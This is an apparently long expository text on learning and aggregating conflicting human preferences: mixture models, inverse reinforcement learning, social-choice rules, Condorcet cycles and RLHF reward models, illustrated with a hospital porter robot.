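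### Fitting a mixture model

Let $\pi_k$ be the share of type $k$, and $f_k(A_i)$ the probability that someone of that type would give person $i$'s answers $A_i$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that person $i$ belongs to type $k$ is

$$\tau_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k f_k(A_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j(A_i)}$$

Take the hospital's three types of porter, and suppose that every porter slips in 10% of answers. A porter puts D (deliver on time) above Y (yield to patients) and Y above Q (keep quiet):

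| Type | Share | Probability of both answers | Product | Probability that he belongs to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, Y, Q | 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.324 | 0.86 |
| Y, Q, D | 0.35 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.0315 | 0.08 |
| Q, D, Y | 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.06 |

If he then puts D above Q, the probability of the first type rises to 0.98. If he puts Q above D, his answers form a cycle. A person of any of the three types would have to slip exactly once to produce that cycle, so the cycle is equally likely under all three, and the probabilities return to their starting values of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

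Usually nobody knows the shares in advance. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The E-step computes every person's $\tau_{ik}$ from the current guess. The M-step then re-estimates the shares and the types, counting a person who has a 0.86 probability of belonging to a type as 86% of a member of that type.

Suppose the hundred porters answer all three questions exactly according to their own orders. The hospital knows the three orders but starts by guessing that they are equally common and that porters slip 10% of the time. The E-step gives each porter a probability of 0.976 for his true type and 0.012 for each of the others. The M-step changes the shares to 39.8, 34.9 and 25.3% and the slip rate to 1.6%. After one more round the shares are 40.0, 35.0 and 25.0%. In real applications the M-step must also work out each type's priorities. EM can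 also get stuck on a poor solution if the first guess was bad. *LiMIIRL* (2021) reports that a better starting point helped to avoid this when clustering simulated behaviour. It also applied its methods to GPS records and found distinct driving styles.

Some versions of EM skip the fractions and assign each person entirely to one type. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes such a version for people's preferences among language models' responses. This shortcut can underestimate the shares of small types. If the porters slip 10% of the time and each is assigned to his most probable type, the hospital should expect shares of about 50, 31 and 19% instead of 40, 35 and 25%, because every porter whose answers fit two types equally well is assigned to the larger one.

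### Firm types or people who waver?

Suppose all the porters answer the three questions on the same morning, and 40 answer as the first type, 35 as the second and 25 as the third. Fitting a mixture model to these answers will produce three firm types and assign each porter to one of them with near certainty. But we should expect the same result from a hundred identical porters who each draw one of the three orders at random every morning and keep it until the evening.

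Porters who drew a new order for every question would be easier to detect, because about a third of them would give answers that form a cycle. If porters instead held firm orders and slipped at a constant rate, at most a quarter would give such answers. Cycles can't appear if each porter answers only one question.

With so little data per person, it may even be impossible to tell which types exist. Imagine two hospitals:

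| Hospital | Half the porters | The other half | D above Y | Y above Q | Q above D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | D, Y, Q | Q, Y, D | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| South | Y, D, Q | Q, D, Y | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two hospitals have no type in common, but single comparisons can't distinguish them. Full rankings of the three norms would, because every porter would put Y in the middle in one hospital and D in the other. *MoPLEx* (2026) describes the general problem that a mixture of several models can't be identified from short rankings. Developers of language models usually collect comparisons of two responses, and earlier methods fitted mixtures of Bradley–Terry models to them. *MoPLEx* instead fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models to longer rankings, with a separate add-on to the language model for each type.

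Longer rankings help to identify the types, but they don't show whether people stay in them. For that, the hospital has to ask the same people again on another day. The best question is the one that divides the porters most evenly, which is Q against D (60 to 40%):

| Porters | Same answer on both days, no slips | Same answer on both days, 10% slips |
|---|---|---|
| Three firm types | 100% | 82% |
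| Everyone draws an order each day | 52% | 51% |

Someone who draws a new order each day repeats his answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Asking one question twice is therefore not enough to classify a single porter, but with a hundred porters it is enough to tell these two possibilities apart.

Real people seem closer to the first row. Participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues repeated their answer about 80% of the time, even on the most divisive pair. Some were much steadier than others, so a realistic model would let people differ in how steady they are as well as what they prefer.

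A single person's preferences can also be a mixture. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) treats a population's preference as a mixture of Plackett–Luce models and derives a property of the combined preference that still holds if each user's preference is a mixture too. This is convenient for anyone who needs to know only the population's overall preference, but it means the property can't be used to tell whether the disagreement is between people or within them.

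### Grouping behaviour

When the data are actions instead of answers, each cluster has to account for whole sequences of actions. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) combines EM with inverse reinforcement learning. The E-step estimates the probability that each recorded sequence came from each cluster. The M-step finds the reward weights that make each cluster's sequences as likely as possible, counting each sequence in proportion to its probability of belonging to that cluster.

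The clusters group runs rather than people. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who heads to the store one day, wanting to get there safely, and rushes to a meeting on another. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) likewise lets one demonstrator switch between reward functions, for instance when sorting onions carefully or by a faster, less accurate method. A hospital using such a method could check afterwards whose runs are in each cluster. Nearly all of a firm porter's runs would be in one cluster, while a wavering porter's would be spread across several.

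Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested a clustering algorithm on twelve runs across a grid with puddles, five from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed five clusters, and the algorithm produced two distinct policies and three copies. It split the probability across clusters for runs that either expert might have made, such as a route that happened to miss the puddles.

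They also tested the method on a simulated highway. One person drove in four styles, such as avoiding both collisions and the verge, or hitting every car but staying on the road. The system then had to imitate a new run in one of these styles. It did much better when it grouped the runs into clusters than when it learned from the new run alone or treated all the runs as one style. Real drivers' styles probably differ less clearly than these four, which one person acted out on request.

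Other methods infer constraints, which people never break, instead of weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one by Qiao and colleagues (2023) for demonstrators who respect different constraints. The method first learns which states and actions are typical of each demonstrator and uses this to divide the runs into groups. Then it alternates between inferring each group's constraints and learning a policy that imitates the group.

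Grouping people by typical states could separate porters like Ines and Omar, who have the same priorities but work on different wards. The hospital would therefore still have to compare the groups in the same conflicts.

### How many types are there?

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had to choose the number of clusters in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let the data determine it. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a type nobody has seen yet. If $M$ runs are already in clusters and $n_k$ of them are in cluster $k$, then before looking at a new run the model assumes

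$$P(\text{cluster }k)=\frac{n_k}{M+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new cluster})=\frac{\alpha}{M+\alpha}$$

With one run from each of the hundred porters and $\alpha=1$, the next run has a 40/101 probability of belonging to the first type and a 1/101 probability of starting a new one. The model then updates these probabilities according to how well each type explains the run. The analyst no longer fixes the number of types but still has to choose $\alpha$, and a larger value makes new types more likely.

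Choi and Kim compared the methods on a simulated highway with three agents:

| Method | Average number of types found | Value lost by following the learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for every run | – | 0.52 |
| EM with at most 3 types | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM with at most 6 types | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process | 3.1 to 3.3 | 0.35 to 0.36 |

EM did worst when it was limited to the true number of types. It found only 2.2 types on average, so it must often have merged two agents, and a merged model may suit neither of them. Allowing more types than necessary let EM keep the agents apart, as in the puddle test. But even then it did worse than fitting every run separately, so grouping people badly can be worse than not grouping them.

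In another simulation, Choi and Kim varied the number of runs per agent. With very few runs, neither clustering method did much better than separate models. Both improved with more runs.

### Borrowing answers from other people

People may also differ by degrees, without forming distinct types. A hierarchical Bayesian model handles this by assuming that each person's weights vary around a group average. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, apply one to Moral Machine answers:

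$$w_i\sim\mathrm{Normal}(w^g,\Sigma^g)$$

Here $w^g$ contains the group's average weights, and $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members differ and which weights tend to go together. For example, if people who care more about infants also care more about pregnant women, a person's answer about an infant helps predict their answer about a pregnant woman.

The effect is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose a porter's own answers suggest a value $x$ with standard error $s$, while the group has average $m$ and standard deviation $t$. The best estimate of his weight is

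$$\hat w=\frac{t^2x+s^2m}{t^2+s^2}$$

Say the hospital's average porter is indifferent between D and Y ($m=0$), porters typically differ from that by 0.5, and D outweighs Y by 2 based on one porter's few answers alone. If the standard error of that 2 is 1, the model's estimate for him is 0.4. If many more answers leave the figure at 2 but reduce its standard error to 0.25, the estimate rises to 1.6. A porter therefore doesn't get enormous weights just because his first few answers all agreed, which could happen when Noothigattu and colleagues fitted each visitor separately.

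Kim and colleagues took 10,000 Moral Machine visitors, fitted models to the first eight answers of each sampled visitor and predicted the other five. They compared their model with three simpler ones in samples of 4 to 128 people:

| Model | Individual weights? | Learns from other people? |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for the 20 characters and other factors | No | Yes |
| One set of weights for abstract features such as "old" or "doctor" | No | Yes |
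| Separate weights for each person | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical model | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy improved with sample size for every model except the third, which can't use other people's answers. The hierarchical model's accuracy rose consistently. Kim and colleagues attribute its advantage over the second model to the individual weights and its advantage over the third to the group's weights. A system can therefore start with the group's weights for a new user and adjust them after each answer.

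The normal distribution has only one peak, however. Suppose half the porters put D far above Y and the other half put Y far above D. Under this model, the most common porter would be midway between the two groups, where there are no porters, and every estimate would be pulled towards that point. A mixture can avoid this by giving each group its own average and variation.

### Country clusters

Kim and colleagues suggest that a group could be a country, a culture or a region. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) used 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories to group countries into three major clusters. The differences between these clusters correlate with modern institutions and deep cultural traits.

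*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* describes the clusters as Western (broadly North America, Europe and Commonwealth countries), Eastern (broadly Asia) and Southern (broadly Central and South America and territories once under French leadership). It adds that people everywhere shared the same nine general preferences, such as sparing more lives and sparing the young, but weighted them differently. For instance, people in the Western cluster were much more likely to strongly prefer saving the larger group. These weights matter when two norms conflict, because one country may accept a trade-off that another rejects even though both care about the same things.

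However, country clusters predict individuals' priorities poorly. Suppose 60% of porters in one hospital rank D above Y, compared with 40% in another. A system that grouped hospitals would separate the two, but predicting each porter's choice from the local majority would be wrong 40% of the time in both. Grouping people by their own answers would put porters from both hospitals in each group.

*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* profiles each of the 51,122 Moral Machine respondents who answered all 13 dilemmas by counting how often their answers followed or disregarded each of several moral principles. These counts are easier to interpret than fitted weights and can't grow without limit. But an answer can follow two principles at once, so the counts alone don't show which principle the person would give up if the two conflicted.

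### Do people stay in their type?

Economists have tested this by asking people to divide money between themselves and a stranger. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, gave 174 Swiss students the same 117 choices twice, three months apart. In some of the choices the stranger had first treated them kindly or unkindly. The researchers dropped 14 students whose answers were too inconsistent to yield individual estimates and fitted a mixture model to the remaining 160. They found three types:

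| Type | Approximate share | What members would pay on average |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | 86 cents to give the stranger a dollar when ahead of them, 19 cents when behind |
| Moderately altruistic | 50% | 15 cents when ahead, 7 cents when behind |
| Averse to being behind | 10% | 78 cents to take a dollar from the stranger when behind |

The representative student in the model was mildly altruistic and would never pay to make the stranger poorer, although up to 20% of the real students did so in some of the choices.

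Bruhin and colleagues chose the number of types partly by how cleanly people fell into them. They measured the ambiguity of the assignments by their entropy:

$$E=-\sum_i\sum_k\tau_{ik}\ln\tau_{ik}$$

The porter who has answered two questions contributes 0.51 to this sum. A third answer that fits the first type reduces his contribution to 0.10, but one that completes a cycle raises it to 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three types. Bruhin and colleagues divided the entropy by the improvement in fit over a model with one type, and the ratio was lowest with three types in both sessions. With two or four types, the estimates also changed significantly between sessions.

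With three types, nearly all assignments were almost certain within each session, but only 121 of the 160 students (76%) were in the same type three months later. About 42% would have matched by chance, so the types do capture something lasting. Membership was least stable in the smallest type, where only 56.5% of its members in the second session had also been in it in the first.

Bruhin and colleagues also used the types to predict how students would behave in ten games where they could repay a stranger's trust. Personality and background explained 5.9% of the variation, and adding the types raised this to 34.9%. Adding individual estimates as well raised it only to 37.4%, even though that required 640 preference parameters instead of 12. The games took place in the same session as the choices used for these estimates, so the result doesn't show how well types predict behaviour months later.

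Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, looked for types in four data sets covering 1,731 people in Switzerland. Their clustering method starts with everyone in one cluster and opens a new one whenever a person's choices are too far from every existing centre. The researchers decide how far is too far. Three types appeared in all four data sets:

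| Type | Share across the data sets |
|---|---|
| Averse to inequality | 45 to 54% |
| Altruistic | 30 to 42% |
| Mainly selfish | 10 to 24% |

A model with these three types predicted 66.5 to 72.5% of new choices exactly, about as many as a separate model for each person did (67.9 to 70.4%). Two types were too few, because selfish people were then grouped with those who dislike inequality in one data set and with the altruists in another.

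Two of the data sets come from the same 467 people, in 2017 and 2020. Fehr and colleagues call the distribution of types remarkably stable, but the selfish share rose from 9.85% to 16.06%. At least 29 people must have joined that type, and more if anyone left it. Shares can also stay the same while people change type, because moves in opposite directions cancel out.

The two studies also found different types. The students included no purely selfish type, and their two altruistic types made up about 90% of the sample. Fehr and colleagues' broader samples contained a large group who pay to reduce inequality in either direction. Types may depend on who takes part and which choices they face, so the types found at one hospital may not fit the porters at another. Both studies concern money, and priorities among norms could be more or less stable than preferences about money.

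### What should a robot do with several types?

The simplest approach is to store one summary model per type. People within a type are fairly similar, so averaging their weights loses less than averaging everyone's. A hospital with three types of people would have only three models to inspect, and staff could choose the one that suits their ward.

If the robot works for one person at a time, it can try to identify that person's type from a few answers or actions. A good first question for a porter is whether Q or D comes first, because only the first type puts D above Q. If porters slip 10% of the time, someone who puts D first belongs to the first type with probability 0.86. This one answer is as informative as the two in the first example. The robot should check again from time to time, since about a quarter of the students changed type within three months. It should also allow for a person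 who fits none of the types, as Choi and Kim's method does.

Until the robot is sure of the type, it can plan against all of them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues weight each type's reward function by the probability that the current user belongs to it, and they show that following the merged function gives the highest expected reward. Suppose three equally quiet routes are available. People who put D above Y count only minutes of delay, people who put Y above D count only disturbed patients, and a minute is as bad as a patient. The hospital's shares are 65 and 35%:

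| Action | Minutes late | Patients disturbed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push through the main corridor | 0 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Wait in the main corridor | 10 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Take the back corridor | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The robot should take the back corridor, which is neither group's first choice but isn't very bad for anyone. If the user then puts D above Y in one answer, the probability that they really hold that priority rises to 94%, and the robot should push through. If the user puts Y above D instead, it should wait.

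Before any answers arrive, this calculation amounts to averaging everyone's weights, as in the Moral Machine system. It still needs a common scale for minutes and patients. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the possible requirements separate, giving the robot a list of formulas in linear temporal logic and a probability for each. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives a table-setting example with two formulas, which have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The behaviour that best fits this belief is to put down the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork where it is.

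A single formula is either satisfied or not, but satisfying several uncertain formulas can be defined in different ways. Shah and colleagues therefore offer four criteria and turn the chosen one into an ordinary planning problem that standard learning algorithms can solve.

The choice of criterion can change what the robot does. Suppose it is carrying an urgent delivery past a ward and assigns the three orders probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If it follows the most probable order, which puts D first, it takes the fast, noisy route. If it chooses the action most likely to match the user's order, it takes the quiet route, because the other two orders both put Q above D and have a combined probability of 0.60.

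## What can be done when majority priorities form a cycle?

Whichever norm the hospital puts first for its robot, a majority of the hundred porters would prefer another. If D (deliver on time) is first, 60 would prefer Q (keep quiet). If Q is first, 75 would prefer Y (yield to patients), and if Y is first, 65 would prefer D.

### Condorcet's paradox and Arrow's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that majorities can contradict each other even when every voter has a consistent ranking. This can happen with just three voters, if each holds a different one of the porters' three orders. According to *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), the discovery was then forgotten for nearly 150 years, until Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow revived it.

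Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure can turn every set of individual rankings into one group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The first is that if everyone ranks $x$ above $y$, the group does too. The second is that the group's ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how people rank those two. The third is that no single person's ranking determines the group's regardless of how everyone else ranks the options.

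Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions, but it doesn't produce a ranking for the porters. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) explains that Arrow's theorem formally generalises this failure, because any procedure that meets the conditions must produce a cycle for some set of voters.

The usual voting rules violate the second condition. The Borda count, for example, ranks Y above D for the hundred porters. If the hospital abolished the quiet norm and counted again, D would beat Y by 65 to 35, although no porter had changed their mind about either. Similarly, adding a decoy can change which of two options an individual chooses.

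### The same porters under different rules

Kemeny's rule picks the order that agrees with as many pairwise preferences as possible. Each of the hundred porters has one preference for each pair of norms, which makes 300 preferences in total.

| Order | Agreements on D and Y | Agreements on Y and Q | Agreements on Q and D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, Y, Q | 65 | 75 | 40 | 180 |
| Y, Q, D | 35 | 75 | 60 | 170 |
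| Q, D, Y | 65 | 25 | 60 | 150 |
| Y, D, Q | 35 | 75 | 40 | 150 |
| D, Q, Y | 65 | 25 | 40 | 130 |
| Q, Y, D | 35 | 25 | 60 | 120 |

Another rule, ranked pairs, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. It accepts Y over Q (75) and D over Y (65), then rejects Q over D (60). The result is again D, Y, Q.

The Borda order is still Y, D, Q, with 110, 105 and 85 points. The newer method in *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) gives the same order here. It repeatedly moves support from each option to the options that beat it, but leaves more with an option whose own wins are large. Y ends up with the most support because it wins by 50 votes and loses by 30, a better balance than D's win by 30 and loss by 20.

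The Kemeny and Borda orders differ partly because each suits a different cause of contradictory preferences. If all porters shared one true order and made mistakes at the same rate on every pair, the Kemeny order would be the most likely to be that true order. The error rate would have to be 40%, because the Kemeny order contradicts 120 of the 300 preferences. The Borda order is the most likely if porters share one scale of importance and judge the differences between norms on it with random error. Neither assumption holds if the porters simply disagree.

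Finding the Kemeny order is easy when there are only six orders to check, but twenty norms have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. A program can't simply settle one pair at a time, because overruling one majority may break several cycles at once, so the best decision about one pair depends on the decisions about others. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A hospital with twenty norms could still find its Kemeny order, because a program can build up the best order from the best orders of smaller sets, and twenty norms have only about a million subsets. This method would be impractical for ranking thousands of possible chatbot responses, because each added response doubles the number of subsets.

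A shortcut is to rank the options by their total wins, as the Borda count does. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites a proof that this ranking never overrules more than five times as many preferences as the best order. For the porters it does much better than that, overruling 150 preferences where the best order overrules 120.

### Why a Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda count

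The single set of weights fitted to all the porters also gave the order Y, D, Q. It predicted that 48% of porters would put D above Y, when 65% do. More data wouldn't correct this, because of how the fit works. When every pair comes up equally often, the likelihood is highest where each norm's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{y\neq x}P(x\text{ over }y)=\sum_{y\neq x}\text{observed share putting }x\text{ over }y$$

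D won 65 comparisons against Y and 40 against Q, for a total of 105. The fit predicts 48 and 57, which gives the same total but shifts 17 of D's wins from Y to Q, because no single scale can reproduce the cycle. A norm's Borda score is its total number of wins, and a higher place on the scale always means more predicted wins, so the fitted order must be the Borda order.

The learned order depends on how often each conflict occurs. Suppose the hospital records three times as many conflicts between D and Y as of the other two kinds, with the same percentages. The fit then gives that pair more weight and predicts 58% for D over Y. The learned order becomes D, Y, Q, even though the porters' preferences haven't changed.

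Many language models are trained using such a fit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model ranks responses by Borda count if the pairs are a uniform random sample. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as who answered or which standard they applied.

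Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admission. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money. Comparisons alone can't correct this, because they don't record how much each person cares. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the options' average utilities from such data.

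Borda counting also gives people a reason to misreport. Suppose six of the 40 porters with the order D, Y, Q reported D, Q, Y instead. Y's score would fall from 110 to 104, and D would come first with 105.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each response a range of scores, which is wide where people's judgments conflict. They tested this on data that mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, without labels showing which were which. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful responses. Judging each response by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

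### Scores that contradict everyone

So far, each norm has had its own score. A system that must judge new responses or new deliveries has to compute scores from features instead, and these scores can contradict a preference that everyone shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for scores that are weighted sums of features, when they are fitted with Bradley–Terry or any of a wide class of similar methods.

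In one example, three options have two features each, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). One group of voters prefers a higher sum of the two features, while the other prefers a lower first feature, so they rank the options in opposite orders. For suitable group sizes, the best-fitting score depends only on the first feature and increases with it. Adding a near-copy of each option hardly changes the fit. If the copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.01, 0.02), both groups prefer it to the original, one because its sum is higher and the other because its first feature is lower, but the fitted score still ranks it below the original.

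Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that disagreement between voters limits the size of the fitted weights. The fit sets those weights mainly to match comparisons that are common or involve large differences, so the tiny step from (0, 0) to its copy has almost no influence. In their version the voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a response that is worse on every principle could still get the higher reward. They prove that more flexible scores, such as polynomials of any fixed degree, don't remove the problem.

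One approach is to collect comparisons that cover all directions evenly and involve equally large differences. Under some further assumptions, a weighted sum then respects unanimous preferences, but it may still contradict majorities that form a consistent order. Ge and colleagues instead change the rule for building the ranking. They fill it from the top, and at each place they consider only the remaining options that a weighted sum could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Of these, they choose the one that wins the most pairwise votes.

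### How often do majorities form cycles?

If each voter picks one of the six rankings of three options at random, three voters produce a cycle 5.6% of the time (12 of 216 combinations), and a very large electorate does so 8.8% of the time. Under another common assumption, that every division of the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely, *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a rate of 1/16. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) got about 6% in a simulation in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that the risk rises to its maximum as all the pairwise votes approach ties. The majorities then form a cycle a quarter of the time, the same rate as for one person who chooses at random between each pair.

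Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows, even if some responses are better than others and people's rankings reflect this. They conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, because scores can't match every majority when there is a cycle. But their proof keeps the number of people fixed. In their model, everyone's ranking comes from the same Plackett–Luce distribution, so the majorities in a large enough population can't form a cycle unless options are exactly tied. Many of these cycles therefore arise by chance because few people are ranking many similar responses, and asking more people would remove them.

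Real elections have far fewer cycles than random rankings. Barbaro and Kurella examined surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with an average of about 1,730 respondents each, and inferred each person's ranking from their ratings of parties or candidates. Only the 2011 Peruvian presidential election appeared to have a cycle at the top, and the cycle disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Other studies count elections without a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other by majority. Todd and Volić analysed ranked elections and internet polls, while *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) also covers data such as Formula 1 results and city rankings.

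| Data | Share without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 538 American elections | 0.4% |
| 1,070 Scottish elections | 1.3% |
| 22,309 internet polls | 26.4% |
| The mixed collection | 14% |
| City rankings within that collection | 63% |

These shares include both ties and cycles. In the mixed collection, 8% of cases had an option that tied with another but lost to none, which leaves 6% with a real cycle at the top, compared with 35% for city rankings. Small electorates probably explain some of the difference, since *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) reports that real cycles are much more common when there are few voters.

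Comparable counts for moral priorities seem to be missing, and those for AI preference data are scarce. *TASTE* (2026) collected people's rankings of AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria. On every criterion, cycles were no more common than the 21.1% expected from random rankings. This is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the raters share a weak common order and don't form factions, because if two factions had opposite orders, the larger one would win every vote and no cycle would form.

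*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of a language-model benchmark, but its voters were performance measures such as accuracy and speed, and it searched many combinations for each subject. Language models' choices can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes these cycles to models switching among several orderings, each consistent on its own.

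### When preferences lie on one line

Elections may have few cycles because voters largely judge parties by their position on a left-right scale. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Majority preferences then can't form a cycle. The middle voter's favourite beats any option to its left, because that voter and everyone whose favourite is further right prefer it, and it beats any option to its right for the same reason in reverse.

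With three options, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the middle one last. The hundred porters fail this test whichever norm is in the middle, because 40 of them rank Q last, 35 rank D last and 25 rank Y last. If those 25 changed their order from Q, D, Y to Q, Y, D, nobody would rank Y last, and the majorities would give the consistent order Y, Q, D.

Preferences over trolley speeds would probably be single-peaked, since a porter who likes to go fast will prefer a medium speed to a slow one. Punctuality, courtesy and quiet have no natural order like the one from slow to fast. Barbaro and Kurella note that when options differ on several dimensions, a majority winner is guaranteed only if voters' preferences have a symmetry that is very unlikely in practice. The low rates of cycles in national elections are therefore weak evidence that cycles are rare among norms.

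### Overruling the smallest majority

If the robot needs one order despite a cycle, the obvious remedy is to overrule the smallest majority, as ranked pairs does. For the porters, this means overruling the 60 who put Q above D.

A few people can change the result. Suppose six of the 40 porters with the order D, Y, Q swap their top two norms. D now beats Y by 59 to 41, which becomes the smallest majority, so the order changes from D, Y, Q to Y, Q, D, and D falls from first place to last. The Borda order stays at Y, D, Q. If the hundred porters were a sample from a larger workforce, each percentage would have a standard error of about five points, so the hospital couldn't be confident which majority was the smallest.

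Nasipuri and colleagues apply this remedy to reward models. They drop enough majority preferences to break every cycle, but never a unanimous one, and then look for a weighted sum of features that reverses as few of the remaining preferences as possible. They tested this method on 2,710 elections in data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to discuss. In each election, five people had ranked four statements.

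| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Their method | 0.4% | 1.7% |

These figures measure agreement with the preferences the method was fitted to, so they don't show how well it would rank new statements.

### Leaving some norms unranked

The hospital could refuse to overrule anyone and adopt a partial order. Dropping every majority that belongs to a cycle would leave all three norms unranked. A less drastic approach is to keep only majorities above two-thirds, which makes a cycle of three norms impossible. By the triangle inequality, the percentages for the three majorities in a cycle can't add up to more than 200, so at least one must be two-thirds or less.

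This leaves Y above Q, a ranking that 75 porters support, and D unranked against both. The robot would reverse its beeping trolley to let a patient pass, but it would need further instructions for the blood delivery. It could ask a nurse, or the hospital could name someone to complete the priority order. Either way, a person has to take responsibility for the choice, whereas averaging everyone's weights hides the fact that a choice was made.

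The majority threshold needed to rule out cycles rises with the number of norms. In a cycle of ten norms, each person can agree with nine of the ten preferences, so only majorities above 90% are guaranteed not to form a cycle. A threshold that high would leave many pairs unranked, including some that were never part of a cycle. It is better to look for actual cycles first. Liu and colleagues show that if there are no ties, any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves, so a hospital with ten norms has to check only 120 groups of three.

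### Deciding each conflict by majority

A robot may not need an order. If every conflict forces it to break one of two norms, it can follow the majority for that pair, putting D over Y, Y over Q and Q over D. This satisfies 200 of the 300 preferences, while the Kemeny order satisfies 180. The robot's behavior is also coherent, because it always does the same thing in the same conflict and never has to compare all three norms.

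The cycle becomes a problem when the robot must choose among all three violations on the same delivery. It can wait and be late, push past the patients, or take the noisy route by the ward.

| What the robot does | Norm it breaks | Porters who object |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | D | 65 would rather it broke Y |
| Pushes past | Y | 75 would rather it broke Q |
| Takes the noisy route | Q | 60 would rather it broke D |

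A robot that compared the actions two at a time might never leave. It would switch from waiting to pushing past the patients, then to the noisy route, and then back to waiting. If it stopped after two comparisons, whoever programmed their order would decide the outcome. The robot would take the noisy route if it first compared waiting with pushing past, but it would wait if it first compared pushing past with the noisy route.

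Such cases therefore need a separate rule. The simplest is to take the action with the fewest objectors, which here is the noisy route. Following the Kemeny order gives the same result, but the hospital would then overrule the 60 porters in every conflict between Q and D. Under the separate rule, it would overrule them only in three-way cases.

### Drawing lots

The robot could also choose at random. A maximal lottery, an idea associated with Peter Fishburn, sets the probabilities so that no action has, on average, more supporters than opponents when compared with the lottery's pick. In a cycle of three, each action's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 30 for D over Y, 50 for Y over Q and 20 for Q over D, so the robot should break D with probability 0.5, Y with probability 0.2 and Q with probability 0.3.

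To check this, suppose someone proposes always breaking Y. This proposal beats breaking D by 30 votes and loses to breaking Q by 50. Its average margin against the lottery is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0, so it has no advantage.

The result isn't a priority among norms in any ordinary sense. D's probability depends only on the margin between Y and Q, so the same calculation would again give D a probability of 0.5 if the porters voted on which norm should come first. D would then be both the norm most likely to come first and the one most likely to give way.

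Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to language models. It trains two models against each other, each to write the response that people would prefer to the other's. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the equilibrium of this game is a maximal lottery. The method replaces scores with a model of pairwise preferences, which can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports that such preference models can learn cycles accurately, though the cycles in its data were constructed deliberately.

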